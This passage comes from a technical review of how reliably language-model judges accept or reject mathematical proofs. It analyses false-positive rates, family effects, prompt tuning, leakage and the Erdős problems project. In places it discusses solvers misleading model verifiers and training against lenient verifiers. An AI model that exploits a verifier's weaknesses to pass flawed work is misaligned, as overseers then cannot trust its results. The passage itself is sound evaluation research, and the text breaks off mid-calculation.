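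The researchers also tested four leading models of September 2025 on 32 problems for which all of the small model's right answers had come from flawed reasoning. Annotators found flawed reasoning in 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. Because of how the problems were chosen, these rates overstate how often the models' right answers would rest on flawed reasoning on ordinary problems. On a geometry problem with four points on a line, all four models overlooked the other orders in which the points could lie. o4-mini's solutions were very terse, so some of its flaws may only be missing detail.

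### What an F1 of 0.90 supported

Wang and colleagues had also asked models to find the flawed solutions with right answers, and even GPT-4o did poorly. The miracle-steps researchers used a stronger judge, the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave it the problem, the right answer, the solution and a description of the six types of flaw. To justify relying on it for their main results, they cited its F1 of 0.90 against human verdicts. They also published the counts behind that figure.

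| Source of problems | Right-answer solutions | Flawed, according to annotators | Flawed ones Gemini accepted | Sound ones Gemini rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 316 | 44 (14%) | 0 | 50 of 272 |
| AIME | 71 | 29 (41%) | 1 | 8 of 42 |
| AMC | 236 | 107 (45%) | 2 | 17 of 129 |
| OlympiadBench | 236 | 124 (53%) | 6 | 18 of 112 |
| All | 859 | 304 (35%) | 9 | 93 of 555 |

The judge's F1 of 0.90 treats sound solutions as the positive class. The judge accepted 83.2% of the sound solutions, and its precision was 98.1%. Because 64.6% of all the solutions were sound, accepting everything would have given an F1 of 0.79, so 0.90 is not very impressive by itself. But the judge accepted only 9 of the 304 flawed solutions, a false-positive rate of 3.0%, with an exact confidence interval from 1.4% to 5.5%. The true interval is wider because many of the solutions answer the same problems. The judge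 was therefore better at catching flaws than its F1 suggests.

These counts support using Gemini 2.5 Pro to filter right-answer solutions from this solver, but not the paper's remark that the model makes very few spurious accusations. Of the 388 solutions it rejected, the annotators considered 93 (24%) sound. On the MATH problems, they considered 50 of its 94 rejections mistaken.

The counts also offer limited support for the paper's main result. It concerns the share of AIME problems for which at least one of 1,024 attempts is both right and soundly reasoned. Replacing the final-answer reward with one based on a marking scheme raised this share from 26.7% to 62.6%, according to Gemini's verdicts. But a single false positive is enough to make an unsolved problem look solved. If a model reaches the right answer by bad reasoning in 50 attempts, and the judge accepts each with an independent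 3% chance, the probability of at least one false positive is

$$1-(1-0.03)^{50} \approx 78\%.$$

The judge's errors are surely not independent, so the real probability is lower, but a 3% rate is still less reassuring here than in a filter. The comparison between the two rewards is probably more reliable than the percentages. Eight of the nine false positives were solutions from the model trained on final answers alone, so the judge's errors may have favoured the weaker model.

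The judge and the annotators were not fully independent either. Gemini had drafted the list of flaw types that the annotators used, and the annotators were allowed to consult large models while grading. Both could have led the annotators to miss some of the same flaws as the judge.

### QEDBench

All of these solutions had a final answer to check. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on proofs, which usually have no such answer. Its 272 problems cover ten subjects at the upper-undergraduate to early-graduate level. They came from textbooks and qualifying exams, and the researchers reworded them so that solvers could not simply recall a published solution.

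Five models wrote a proof for each problem: Gemini 3.0 Pro, GPT-5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, o3-deep-research and DeepSeek-Prover-V2. The 48 expert graders had PhD-level training, graded only within their own fields and spent more than 1,000 hours on the work in total. Where possible, two experts graded each problem, and a third settled disagreements. The graders scored each proof 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 1. A proof needed at least 0.9 to pass, which allowed a small oversight (0.9) but not a small logical error (0.75).

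Seven models then graded the same proofs with a marking scheme for each problem. They had to return only a score, which they explained afterwards. This may have put models that do not reason before answering at a disadvantage. In additional runs, the models also wrote an analysis, and they often identified a serious flaw but still gave a generous score.

The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. This table shows how three of the judges compared with them.

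| Judge | Flawed proofs accepted | Sound proofs rejected | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 38.0% | 9% | 83% | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.6% | 12.3% | 82% | 0.85 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 74.8% | 2% | 73% | 0.84 |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 68% | 0.81 |

The precision and F1 figures are calculations from the published rates, as are the shares of sound proofs that GPT-5.2 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick rejected. For DeepSeek-V3, out of every 100 proofs, 67.7 are sound and the judge accepts 59.4 of them. It also accepts 12.8 of the 32.3 flawed ones. With sound proofs as the positive class,

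$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 59.4}{2 \times 59.4 + 12.8 + 8.3} \approx 0.85.$$

Llama 4 Maverick accepts 66.0 of the sound proofs and 24.2 of the flawed ones, which gives an F1 score of 0.84. It accepts nearly twice the share of flawed proofs that DeepSeek-V3 does, but their F1 scores differ by only about 0.01 because most of the proofs are sound and Llama 4 Maverick rejects very few of the sound ones.

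About 440 proofs failed, so each false-positive rate has a margin of error of about 4 to 5 points, or somewhat more because each problem has five proofs. That margin is too wide to show whether GPT-5.2 Pro or DeepSeek-V3 has the lower false-positive rate, but Llama 4 Maverick's is clearly higher than both.

### How bad the accepted proofs were

Some of these false positives were close calls. One problem asked solvers to show that two number fields are not isomorphic. An expert gave Gemini 3.0 Pro's proof 0.75, partly because it did not justify the standard fact that an isomorphism between number fields leaves every rational number unchanged. The expert's comment began, "Small improvements required to make the writing perfect." A score of 0.9 from a judge would have counted as a false positive, but many mathematicians would probably agree with it.

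Close calls probably don't explain most of the 38%. The experts' scores averaged 0.795 over all proofs, and every passing proof scored 0.9 or 1, so the failed proofs must have averaged between 0.37 and 0.58. Many of them therefore had serious flaws. Expert mistakes can't explain most of the 38% either. If the experts had wrongly failed 5% of the sound proofs, those would make up only 11% of the failed proofs.

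The judges also accepted some very bad proofs. One algebra problem, apparently by mistake, asked for a proof of a false statement. Several solvers "proved" it, for example by falsely claiming that polynomials in two variables form a principal ideal domain. The experts gave such proofs 0, but nearly every judge gave them 0.9.

In another problem, half of an "if and only if" statement was false. DeepSeek-V3 acknowledged that one solution gave a valid counterexample to the false half, but scored the solution only 0.75 because the task was to write a proof.

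The measured rates may even be a little too low because they include cases where the solver timed out and returned only the problem and an error message. These count as flawed solutions that the judge correctly rejected, although they contained no proof to check. GPT-5.2 Pro absurdly gave several of them 0.25 or 0.5, but these were still failing scores.

### Subjects and marking schemes

The judges' leniency varied by subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's average score was 0.36 above the experts' and Qwen 2.5 Max's was 0.30 above. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3's average was 0.14 below the experts' and Grok 4's was 0.15 below. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that judges give high scores to combinatorial arguments that only look rigorous. In complex analysis, the judges seem to mark down proofs for leaving out routine steps that experts take for granted.

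That may be right, but some of the difference would appear even if a judge had the same error rates in every subject. If a share $x$ of the proofs are sound, the judge's pass rate exceeds the experts' by

$$FPR\,(1-x) - FNR\,x.$$

With DeepSeek-V3's overall rates, this is +19 points when 40% of proofs are sound and −7 points when 90% are. Combinatorics was among the hardest subjects for the solvers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on 27.3% of the combinatorics problems and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on 9.1%, so there were many flawed proofs that a judge could wrongly accept. Showing that a judge is worse at combinatorics would require its false-positive rate on that subject. The samples are also small. The combinatorics pass rates are all multiples of one eleventh, which suggests there were only 11 problems.

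The judges are also far less useful as filters when few of the proofs are correct. If GPT-5.2 Pro's overall error rates held for DeepSeek-Prover-V2's combinatorics proofs, only about a fifth of the accepted proofs would be correct.

The researchers then gave the judges a stricter marking scheme, which penalised using advanced theorems without deriving them. The table shows the results for all seven judges, again with F1 calculated from the published rates.

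| Judge, stricter scheme | Flawed proofs accepted | Sound proofs rejected | Agreement with experts | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 34.4% | 11.0% | 81.6% | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 16.1% | 77.9% | 0.84 |
| Grok 4 | 39.4% | 10.1% | 80.6% | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.1% | 7.7% | 81.7% | 0.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 41.5% | 7.9% | 81.5% | 0.87 |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 59.5% | 6.3% | 76.9% | 0.84 |
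| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.1% | 3.4% | 74.9% | 0.84 |

DeepSeek-V3, Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick now have the same F1 score to two decimal places, although they accept 35%, 60% and 72% of flawed proofs, respectively. Their balanced accuracies differ, at 0.74, 0.67 and 0.62.

The stricter scheme lowered false-positive rates by only 3 to 5 points for the three judges in the earlier table, and it slightly increased the number of sound proofs they rejected. GPT-5.2 Pro's correlation with the experts fell from 0.69 to 0.67. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that judges largely ignore the marking scheme and apply their own standards for a good proof.

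The small effect on error rates fits that conclusion, but the correlation is weak evidence for it. The experts had graded by the original scheme, so a judge that followed the stricter one perfectly would have agreed with them less. Both schemes were detailed and specific to each problem, so the experiment does not show how much a judge gains from having a marking scheme rather than none.

There was little evidence for two other explanations of the leniency. Judges favoured solvers from their own model family by an estimated 0.03 points at most on the 0-to-1 scale. Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick gave somewhat higher scores to proofs dense with mathematical notation, but the correlations were only about 0.16.

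### Judges tested later in 2026

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, August 2026) tested newer judges on the 1,000 Olympiad-level proofs that Luong and colleagues had used in 2025. The judges saw a reference solution but not the marking scheme, and a proof needed 6 points out of 7 to pass. Human graders had failed 659. Three inexpensive open models judged all 1,000 proofs, while Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged a random 200, of which the human graders had failed 143. The error rates below are calculated from the published scores.

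| Judge | Proofs judged | Flawed proofs accepted | Sound proofs rejected | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 200 | 17% | 7% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning | 200 | 18% | 11% | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,000 | 10% | 19% | 0.81 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1,000 | 18% | 11% | 0.79 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1,000 | 28% | 5% | 0.77 |
| Majority of the three open models | 1,000 | 16% | 9% | 0.82 |
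| All three open models | 1,000 | 7% | 22% | 0.81 |

Most of these false-positive rates are at most half of GPT-5.2 Pro's 38%. Much of the difference probably comes from the test rather than from better models, because GPT-OSS-120B came out in August 2025, before GPT-5.2 Pro, and accepted only 18% of flawed proofs here. The problems are of a different kind, the judges had a reference solution, and the graders may have used a different standard for accepting a proof. The 38% is therefore not a general limit on what model judges can do, although Gonzalez and colleagues refer to a "reliability ceiling".

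In these results, DeepSeek-V4-Flash rejected sound proofs at a higher rate than it accepted flawed ones, which suggests that model judges are not always lenient.

F1 is as unhelpful here as it was for QEDBench. It is slightly higher for the majority vote than for the unanimous one, although the majority vote accepts more than twice as many flawed proofs. Human graders had still failed about one in seven of the proofs that all three models passed.

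The inexpensive models made pass/fail decisions about as well as the expensive ones. Grayzel thinks that the reference solution reduced the need for a stronger model. The results of Naik and colleagues, published in April 2026, fit this explanation. Their judges had no reference solution, and average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at low reasoning effort, with some variation by prompt. The small open models accepted flawed proofs at a rate 13.3 percentage points higher, on average, than the frontier models did. The two groups' rates of rejecting sound proofs differed by only 1.1 points.

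Naik and colleagues also read some of the flawed proofs that GPT-OSS-120B had accepted, and they describe two kinds of error. Sometimes the model repeated the flawed reasoning word for word and labeled it valid. At other times it identified a missing argument, supplied one itself, and accepted the proof as if the solver had written that argument. A reference-free verifier may be especially prone to this second error, because it has to work out the mathematics itself and can confuse its own work with what the solver showed.

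*GTBench* (June 2026) compared a model judge with three experts on graph-theory proofs. The judge's kappa with each expert was between 0.48 and 0.51. The judge passed 27% of Mistral Large 3's proofs, while the experts passed 12%, so it must have accepted at least 17% of the proofs that they failed. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had to reason step by step, the judge was too harsh, passing none of its proofs while the experts passed 18%. The judge's percentages are again multiples of one eleventh, so each may come from only 11 proofs.

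Giving partial credit is still harder for models than deciding whether a proof passes. On the altered Olympiad proofs that Ospanov and colleagues used in October 2026, all 20 models agreed with the experts less than two experts agreed with each other. The experts' own agreement was not especially high. They gave exactly the same grade out of 7 only 58% of the time, though they were within one point 85% of the time.

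Outside mathematics, a verifier can have a false-positive rate of a few percent against expert grades. GPT-6.1-Sol's rate was 2.7% on the investment-banking items of Dücker and colleagues. But each of those items is a single requirement, often one the verifier can check by opening a file, whereas a proof can fail at any step. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often the same model would accept a flawed proof.

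## Why a verifier does worse on new solutions than on its benchmark

In tests by Naik and colleagues, GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort accepted only 5% of the flawed proofs in a set of 1,000 Olympiad-level proofs from IMO-Bench. The closely related GPT-5.2 Pro accepted 38% of the flawed proofs in QEDBench, which are university-level, more than seven times the first rate. The two tests differ in their problems, solvers, prompts and grading standards, so this comparison can't show which difference mattered. Other experiments have varied these factors more or less separately.

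### Stronger solvers make fewer obvious errors

A weak solver often contradicts itself, makes arithmetic mistakes or stops before giving an answer. A verifier can catch these errors without understanding the problem well. A strong solver makes fewer of them, so a larger share of its flawed solutions are internally consistent but build on a mistake, such as a case missed at the start.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models (GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters) verify solutions written by the same 15, without a reference. They used 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 questions testing knowledge of 14 disciplines and 901 questions on reasoning in ordinary language. They judged solutions against an answer key, so "flawed" here means only that the final answer was wrong.

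The researchers measured false positives only on problems that every solver had got wrong at least once in 64 attempts, so that difficulty would not distort the comparison. They took one wrong solution to each problem from each solver. On the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. In all three domains, nearly all the verifiers accepted a larger share of wrong solutions from stronger solvers, while their acceptance of right solutions rose only slightly. The trend also held for a verifier with 235 billion parameters, for two other prompts and, apparently more weakly, for two reasoning models.

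A better solver may therefore put almost as many flawed solutions into a training set as a worse one. If Llama-3.1-8B gets 40% of 1,000 problems right, it writes 600 wrong solutions, and the verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, accepts 192 of them. If Qwen3-32B gets 80% right, it writes only 200 wrong solutions, but the verifier accepts 166.

To test the surface-error explanation, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini check 98,782 wrong solutions for contradictions, basic mathematical mistakes and missing final answers. The share of solutions with such errors fell as the solvers got stronger. In one example, the verifier rejected a solution in which Llama-3.1-8B worked out that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, then counted this case among the even sums and concluded that an even sum was certain.

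This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the analysis didn't check whether verifiers accept wrong solutions more often when they lack surface errors. A more direct test would take wrong solutions from a single solver and compare how often a verifier accepts those with and without surface errors. Mistakes in the answer key may also account for some of the 51-point rise, though probably not all of it. When the key is wrong, a strong solver is more likely than a weak one to give the true answer, and a verifier that correctly accepts that answer is counted as making a false positive.

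All these models date from 2024 and 2025, so the 83% is not an estimate for current verifiers. A larger verifier would not necessarily solve the problem. GPT-4o caught more errors than Qwen2.5-7B, but its advantage shrank as the solver improved.

Training a verifier on old solutions can make this problem worse. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained three models in three ways, producing nine judges that pick the right solution to an Olympiad-style problem from a pair. The training solutions came from weak solvers, which got 17% to 26% of the problems right. All nine judges did worse on pairs from stronger solvers, which got 42% to 50% right.

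Some of that drop would occur with any judge, because the stronger solvers' errors are harder to spot. Another part came from outdated training data, since judges trained on the stronger solvers' solutions were more accurate on them than the old judges in every case, by up to 7.6 percentage points. The retrained judges lost little or no accuracy on the weak solvers' solutions. The judges only chose between two solutions, so the experiment doesn't give false-positive rates.

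One can check whether a change of solver has had this effect by having experts grade the old and new solvers' solutions to the same problems, then comparing the verifier's false-positive rates on the two sets. A rise in the verifier's acceptance rate is not enough evidence, because a better solver should also raise it.

### Harder problems and unfamiliar subjects

Zhou and colleagues defined a problem's difficulty by how often the 15 models solved it. The verifiers rejected more correct solutions on harder problems, but their false-positive rates showed no clear trend with difficulty.

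A verifier probably does worse on new solutions because, without a reference answer, it often solves the problem itself and compares answers. In one example, Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, Bob moves one back, and the problem asks how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. A small model correctly answered 1/3, but GPT-4o, acting as the verifier, got 1/5 and rejected the solution. GPT-4.1-mini judged that 39.1% of GPT-4o's mistaken rejections on hard problems contained an error in GPT-4o's own solution.

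The same habit can produce false positives when a question has few possible answers. If there are three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one at random, it will agree with half of the solver's wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues give a similar explanation for why verifiers did worse than chance on the hardest reasoning questions.

Unlike the other models, two reasoning models also had false-positive rates that rose with difficulty. This pattern may be the more relevant one because most strong verifiers now reason at length before giving a verdict, but both models were versions of Qwen3.

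A verifier's accuracy also depends on the subject. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a different benchmark from VerifierBench, has 3,989 questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, at the level of university courses or academic competitions. One model, QwQ-32B, answered all of them, and experts judged 45% of its answers correct. Two annotators labelled each answer and a third person reviewed their work. The verifiers had access to the reference answer.

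When it saw only the final answer, the best specialised verifier, xVerify-9B-C, was 96.5% accurate in chemistry, 91.8% in physics, 89.2% in biology and 89.1% overall. The four subjects have about 1,000 questions each, so the verifier's accuracy in mathematics must have been about 79%.

These accuracies are consistent with a wide range of false-positive rates. If 55% of the answers were wrong in every subject, and all of the verifier's errors were false positives, it would have accepted about 6% of the wrong answers in chemistry and 38% in mathematics. If all its errors were false negatives, it would have accepted no wrong answers in either subject. The subjects may also differ in how hard the questions are and in how many ways one can write the same answer. In chemistry, for instance, the annotators had to treat "NaCl" and "sodium chloride" as the same.

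Because all the answers in VerifyBench came from QwQ-32B, it can't show how well a verifier would judge another solver's answers. It also provides little evidence about reference-free verifiers, which need to know the subject well enough to work out the answer.

An overall score on a mixed benchmark can hide all of this, so evaluators should break down both error rates by subject and difficulty. If the verifier's explanations show that it often rejects sound solutions because its own answer was wrong, the problems are probably too hard for it.

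### Verifiers that share the solver's mistakes

A model that has learned a false lemma will tend to use it when solving problems and to accept it when verifying solutions. Related models may have learned the same lemma from similar training data. The verifier would accept the lemma from any solver, but related models use it more often, so it can wrongly accept more of their solutions without being biased towards them.

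*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models from seven families on nine sets of problems, including mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions. Each model judged solutions from itself, from other models in its family, and from other families. Among the 21 post-trained models, better solvers accepted more wrong solutions from themselves and their families, but slightly fewer from other families.

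The researchers then measured how similar the solutions of 12 models were. They converted each solution into a list of numbers representing its content and compared these lists for every pair of models. The more similar the solver's and verifier's solutions were, the more wrong solutions the verifier accepted. This was true for both the 24 pairings within a family and the 108 between families.

Post-training for reasoning made Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 better solvers, but afterwards they accepted more of their own wrong solutions. They did become more useful as verifiers of solutions from other model families.

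Lu and colleagues suggest this is partly because some models already check their work while solving. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of those from the DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model has already corrected the errors it can find, the errors left when it checks the solution again will mostly be ones it can't find.

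The solver's strength could also explain some of these results. A strong model judging its own work sees a strong solver's errors, while the average over other families includes errors by much weaker solvers. The most striking figures from Zhou and colleagues have the reverse problem. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B are related, so shared mistakes may have contributed to the 83%.

By contrast, Gonzalez and colleagues found a family effect on QEDBench of at most about 0.03 points on a 0-to-1 scale, after adjusting for each judge's general strictness and the experts' grade for each proof.

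This is good evidence against a general preference for relatives, but it doesn't rule out shared mistakes. The estimate averages over all the proofs, only about a third of which were flawed. If judges gave their relatives' flawed proofs an extra 0.10 and scored the sound ones normally, the average effect would be about 0.03. The judges also had a marking scheme for each problem, which may have helped them catch mistakes they would otherwise have shared.

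Other studies disagree about the size of family effects. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) warns that a simple comparison can confuse bias with real differences in quality, but cites a study that still found a family bias after adjusting for quality. Most of the models tested on the Open Proof Corpus also judged their own proofs less accurately than other models' proofs. Using an unrelated verifier seems sensible, especially without a reference, but it's hard to say how many false positives this would prevent.

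Models with different brand names can be related. The DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models, for example, are Qwen models trained on the outputs of a DeepSeek model. Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. When Ospanov and colleagues gave leading reasoning models a marking scheme for Olympiad proofs, the models' grades typically had a correlation above 0.7 with each other and agreed noticeably less with the human grades.

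One can look for shared mistakes by running two verifiers, one related to the solver and one unrelated, on the same solutions that experts have marked as flawed. If the related verifier accepts more of them, one can have it solve those problems from scratch. If it repeats the solver's mistake, that suggests the two models share a misconception, while a correct solution suggests the verifier didn't check the solver's work carefully enough.

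### Prompts, settings and changing verdicts

A false-positive rate is specific to a model, prompt and settings. Naik and colleagues tested six models on three sets of Olympiad-level proofs that human experts had graded. They ran the two leading models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at low and high reasoning effort. The other four were open models from the GPT-OSS and Qwen3.5 families. They tested each model with three prompts: one with minimal instructions, one that required a strict step-by-step check and one based on a seven-point marking scale.

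The strict prompt lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3% at high reasoning effort. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of sound proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected. If the 27.3% is in percentage points, and the model didn't start accepting more flawed proofs, then the share of sound proofs it accepted fell by at least 54.6 points. Naik and colleagues suggest that a model checking one step at a time may object to an apparent gap that the proof fills later.

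Used as a filter, this version of GPT-5.2 would let very few flawed proofs into a training set but discard most of the sound ones. Its benchmark score under another prompt would poorly predict either error rate.

The researchers also gave each model every proof three times with the same prompt. Qwen3.5-35B gave the same verdict all three times on 76.8% of the proofs in one set and changed its verdict on the other 23.2%. When three verdicts aren't unanimous, two of the three possible pairs disagree, so two single runs would disagree on about 15% of the proofs (two thirds of 23.2%). The leading models were more consistent, and the least consistent of them beat the best open model by about 7.6 percentage points.

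Random changes like these don't bias the average false-positive rate, but they matter if a pipeline runs the verifier more times on each solution than the benchmark did. Suppose the verifier accepts a particular flawed proof 30% of the time. If the pipeline runs it again after a rejection and keeps the proof if the second run accepts it, the chance of a false positive rises to 51%.

More reasoning made the models more consistent, but it didn't always make them more accurate. Gemini 3.1 Pro at low effort had the highest average balanced accuracy of any model at any effort setting, so it must have done worse at high effort. The length limit can matter even more. In some of the VerifyBench tests, the verifier could write only eight tokens, which is a few words. A model that explains its reasons first may not reach a verdict within that limit, and Li and colleagues gave verifiers a zero when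 their output contained no valid verdict.

A single score can also hide the effect of removing the marking scheme. When Ospanov and colleagues removed it for one set of altered Olympiad proofs, the correlation between the graders' scores and the reference grades fell from 0.67 to 0.46, but the average error improved slightly, from 1.83 points to 1.74. A consensus of models produced the reference grades for this set, so they are weaker evidence than expert grades would be.

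A difference in settings is the easiest of these causes to test for, because it requires no new expert grades. One can rerun the benchmark, preferably several times, with the exact configuration the verifier has in actual use. If the error rates change on the same solutions, the change can't be due to the solver or the problems.

### Tuning and leakage

Developers often try many prompts on a benchmark and report the score of the best one. That prompt is usually better than average, but its score is also partly due to luck on those particular solutions.

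Suppose 20 prompts all have a true false-positive rate of 20%, and a developer tests each of them on 100 flawed solutions. If the prompts' errors are independent, the lowest of the 20 measured rates will be about 13% on average. On new solutions, that prompt's rate will return to 20%. In practice, similar prompts tend to make the same errors, so the gap is smaller.

A threshold set on the benchmark can also let through more flawed solutions from a new solver. Suppose a verifier's scores for flawed benchmark solutions are normally distributed with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. A threshold of 0.83 will let through 5% of them. If a new solver's flawed solutions are slightly more convincing and average 0.6, the same threshold will let through about 13%. This can happen even if the original measurement was accurate.

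Naik and colleagues tuned their verifier by having Claude Code, an AI coding agent, search for prompts that would help GPT-OSS-120B find the errors in 140 flawed proofs from IMO-Bench. With the 12 resulting prompts combined, the verifier caught all but three of the errors. The researchers had asked for general prompts, but one prompt includes an instruction to watch for false lemmas about removing an edge from a tree, with a star-shaped graph as the example. That instruction seems to be based on one particular proof.

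The agent then searched for the set of prompts and the number of votes required for acceptance that maximised balanced accuracy on those 140 flawed and 60 sound proofs. The researchers tested the best candidates on 400 more examples and used the results to choose one. The chosen combination runs eight different prompts a total of 12 times and accepts a proof if at least eight runs accept it. The prompt about trees is not one of the eight.

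With this method, GPT-OSS-120B accepted 14% of the flawed proofs in the full IMO-Bench set, the same share as Gemini 3.1 Pro at low effort. But the full set includes the 200 proofs used in the search, so the 14% may be somewhat too low. The 400 further examples don't give an unbiased estimate either, because they were used in choosing the winner.

Results on the other two sets of proofs are more convincing. On one, ProofBench, the method raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, even though the search had used a different model and different proofs. Most of the improvement therefore seems to be real. However, all the problems were at Olympiad level, so these results are not evidence about research mathematics or other subjects.

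Leakage occurs when material from the benchmark gets into the verifier's training data. The verifier may then have memorized the answer to a problem, or the common mistakes on it, without being any better at checking unfamiliar work. Singh and colleagues tested their trained judges on new solutions to problems from the training set and on solutions to new problems of the same kind. Nearly all the judges did worse on the new problems. The training data must therefore exclude the benchmark's problems as well as its solutions.

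It is harder to check what a model saw in its original training on web text. Gonzalez and colleagues searched for online solutions to QEDBench's problems and reached a clear result for 214 of them, of which 88 had solutions online. The solvers' average score was 0.017 higher on those 88, which is not a significant difference. This is mildly reassuring about the solvers, but nobody compared the judges' error rates on problems with and without online solutions.

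Tuning and leakage both make a verifier perform worse on fresh problems of the same type and difficulty, with the solver, prompt and settings unchanged. Problems that appeared after the verifier's training ended are best for detecting leakage.

### The Erdős problems project

In the Erdős project described earlier, most of the solutions that the verifier accepted were wrong. Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia, an agent that uses Google's Gemini Deep Think, on the 700 open problems, and it returned 212 potentially correct solutions.

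A quick first screening narrowed the 212 solutions to 27 candidates, which specialists examined closely. In the final count, 12 of the 212 were too ambiguous to grade, for example because the question was open-ended. Of the other 200, 137 (68.5%) were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct, including 13 that solved the intended problem.

The 68.5% is the share of accepted solutions that were flawed, not the verifier's false-positive rate, which also depends on how many flawed solutions it rejected. The agent returned nothing for 488 problems, and the paper doesn't report how many candidate solutions it had written for them.

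If it had written exactly one candidate for each of these problems, and all 488 were flawed, the false-positive rate would be

$$\frac{137}{137+488} = \frac{137}{625} \approx 22\%.$$

Other assumptions give very different rates.

| Flawed candidates that the verifier rejected | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| None | 137/137 = 100% |
| One for half of the 488 problems | 137/381 = 36% |
| One for each of the 488 problems | 137/625 = 22% |
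| Five for each of the 488 problems | 137/2,577 = 5% |

The 22% is therefore an illustration rather than an estimate. It shows that a verifier doesn't need to be especially bad to produce a list in which two thirds of the solutions are flawed. In that scenario, about 9% of all candidates would be sound (63 of 688). When a similar share of solutions is sound (10%), the verifier in the running example has a precision of 34.5%, close to the 31.5% here.

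The project is weak evidence that Aletheia's verifier did worse on open problems than on a benchmark, because the shortage of sound solutions could explain the result without any change in the verifier's error rates. There is still good reason to suspect that it did worse, because the problems were hard, the solver was strong, and the verifier was part of the same agent as the solver.

The 50 technically correct solutions that missed the intended problem have a different cause. A few problems were worded incorrectly, some of them in Erdős's own papers. More often, Aletheia chose the wrong meaning of a technical term, such as "completeness" or "convolution", because nobody had given it the definitions listed on the website. If the verifier didn't have these definitions either, it could not have noticed the mistake. Counting these 50 as flawed would raise the rate in the one-candidate scenario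 from 22% to 28% (187 of 675).

Even the 13 successes took a lot of work to confirm. Five were solutions that Aletheia had found in the literature, and three more turned out to have earlier solutions. That left five that seemed new, down from an earlier count of nine, and three of those five solved only part of a problem. Checking the literature and the intended meaning of the problems took the team longer than any other step.

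### Later attempts on open problems

Later systems have solved much more important problems, but announcements of successes rarely include the number of failed attempts. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, avoids this omission by fixing the list of problems in advance. Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, chose 68 conjectures for their interest and difficulty, all still open in August 2026. Each AI system had up to $300 and 72 hours per conjecture to prove or disprove it in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them, presumably two, and the other four systems solved none.

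A separate program checks that the submission proves exactly the required statement and runs the whole proof through Lean's kernel again, so the benchmark has no model-based verifier for a stronger solver to mislead. Bloom also chose or reviewed the formal statements. But a system may find a correct argument and fail to write it in Lean, so the 3% may understate what the systems can do. The 3% also isn't comparable with Aletheia's 13 out of 700, because Bloom deliberately left out the easier and more obscure problems.

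A system can solve the wrong problem even when its proof is formal. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which a system worked on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and settled nine. These nine statements belonged to seven problems, and the system unambiguously solved only four. For the other three, it had settled a variant, some of the parts, or one reading of an unclear term.

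Verification programs written for individual problems can make the opposite error, rejecting correct solutions. Another benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, uses such programs. In July 2026, its developers removed two problems because the programs could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough.

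## What happens when a verifier selects solutions or trains the solver

A false-positive rate measured on a fixed sample counts each flawed solution once. In use, a pipeline may keep sampling until a solution passes, or a training run may reward the solver for solutions that pass. Both make the flawed solutions that the verifier misses more common, so the measured rate can understate the harm.

### Sampling until something passes

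Suppose a solver gets a particular problem right on a share $p$ of its attempts, and a pipeline draws attempts until the verifier accepts one. An attempt is both sound and accepted with probability $a = TPR\cdot p$. It is accepted at all with probability $s = a + FPR\,(1-p)$. For the first acceptance to come on attempt $i$ and be sound, the verifier has to reject $i-1$ attempts and then accept a sound one. Adding up these chances gives

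$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}(1-s)^{i-1}a=\frac{a}{s}=\frac{TPR\cdot p}{TPR\cdot p+FPR\,(1-p)}.$$

This is the earlier formula for precision, with the solver's success rate on this one problem in place of the base rate. It does not depend on the number of draws. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives the version for a pipeline that gives up after $N$ attempts. Such a pipeline ends with a sound solution with probability $\frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$. A larger $N$ raises the probability that some solution passes, but not the probability that a passing solution is sound.

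The verifier in the running example accepts 95% of sound solutions and 20% of flawed ones, which gives:

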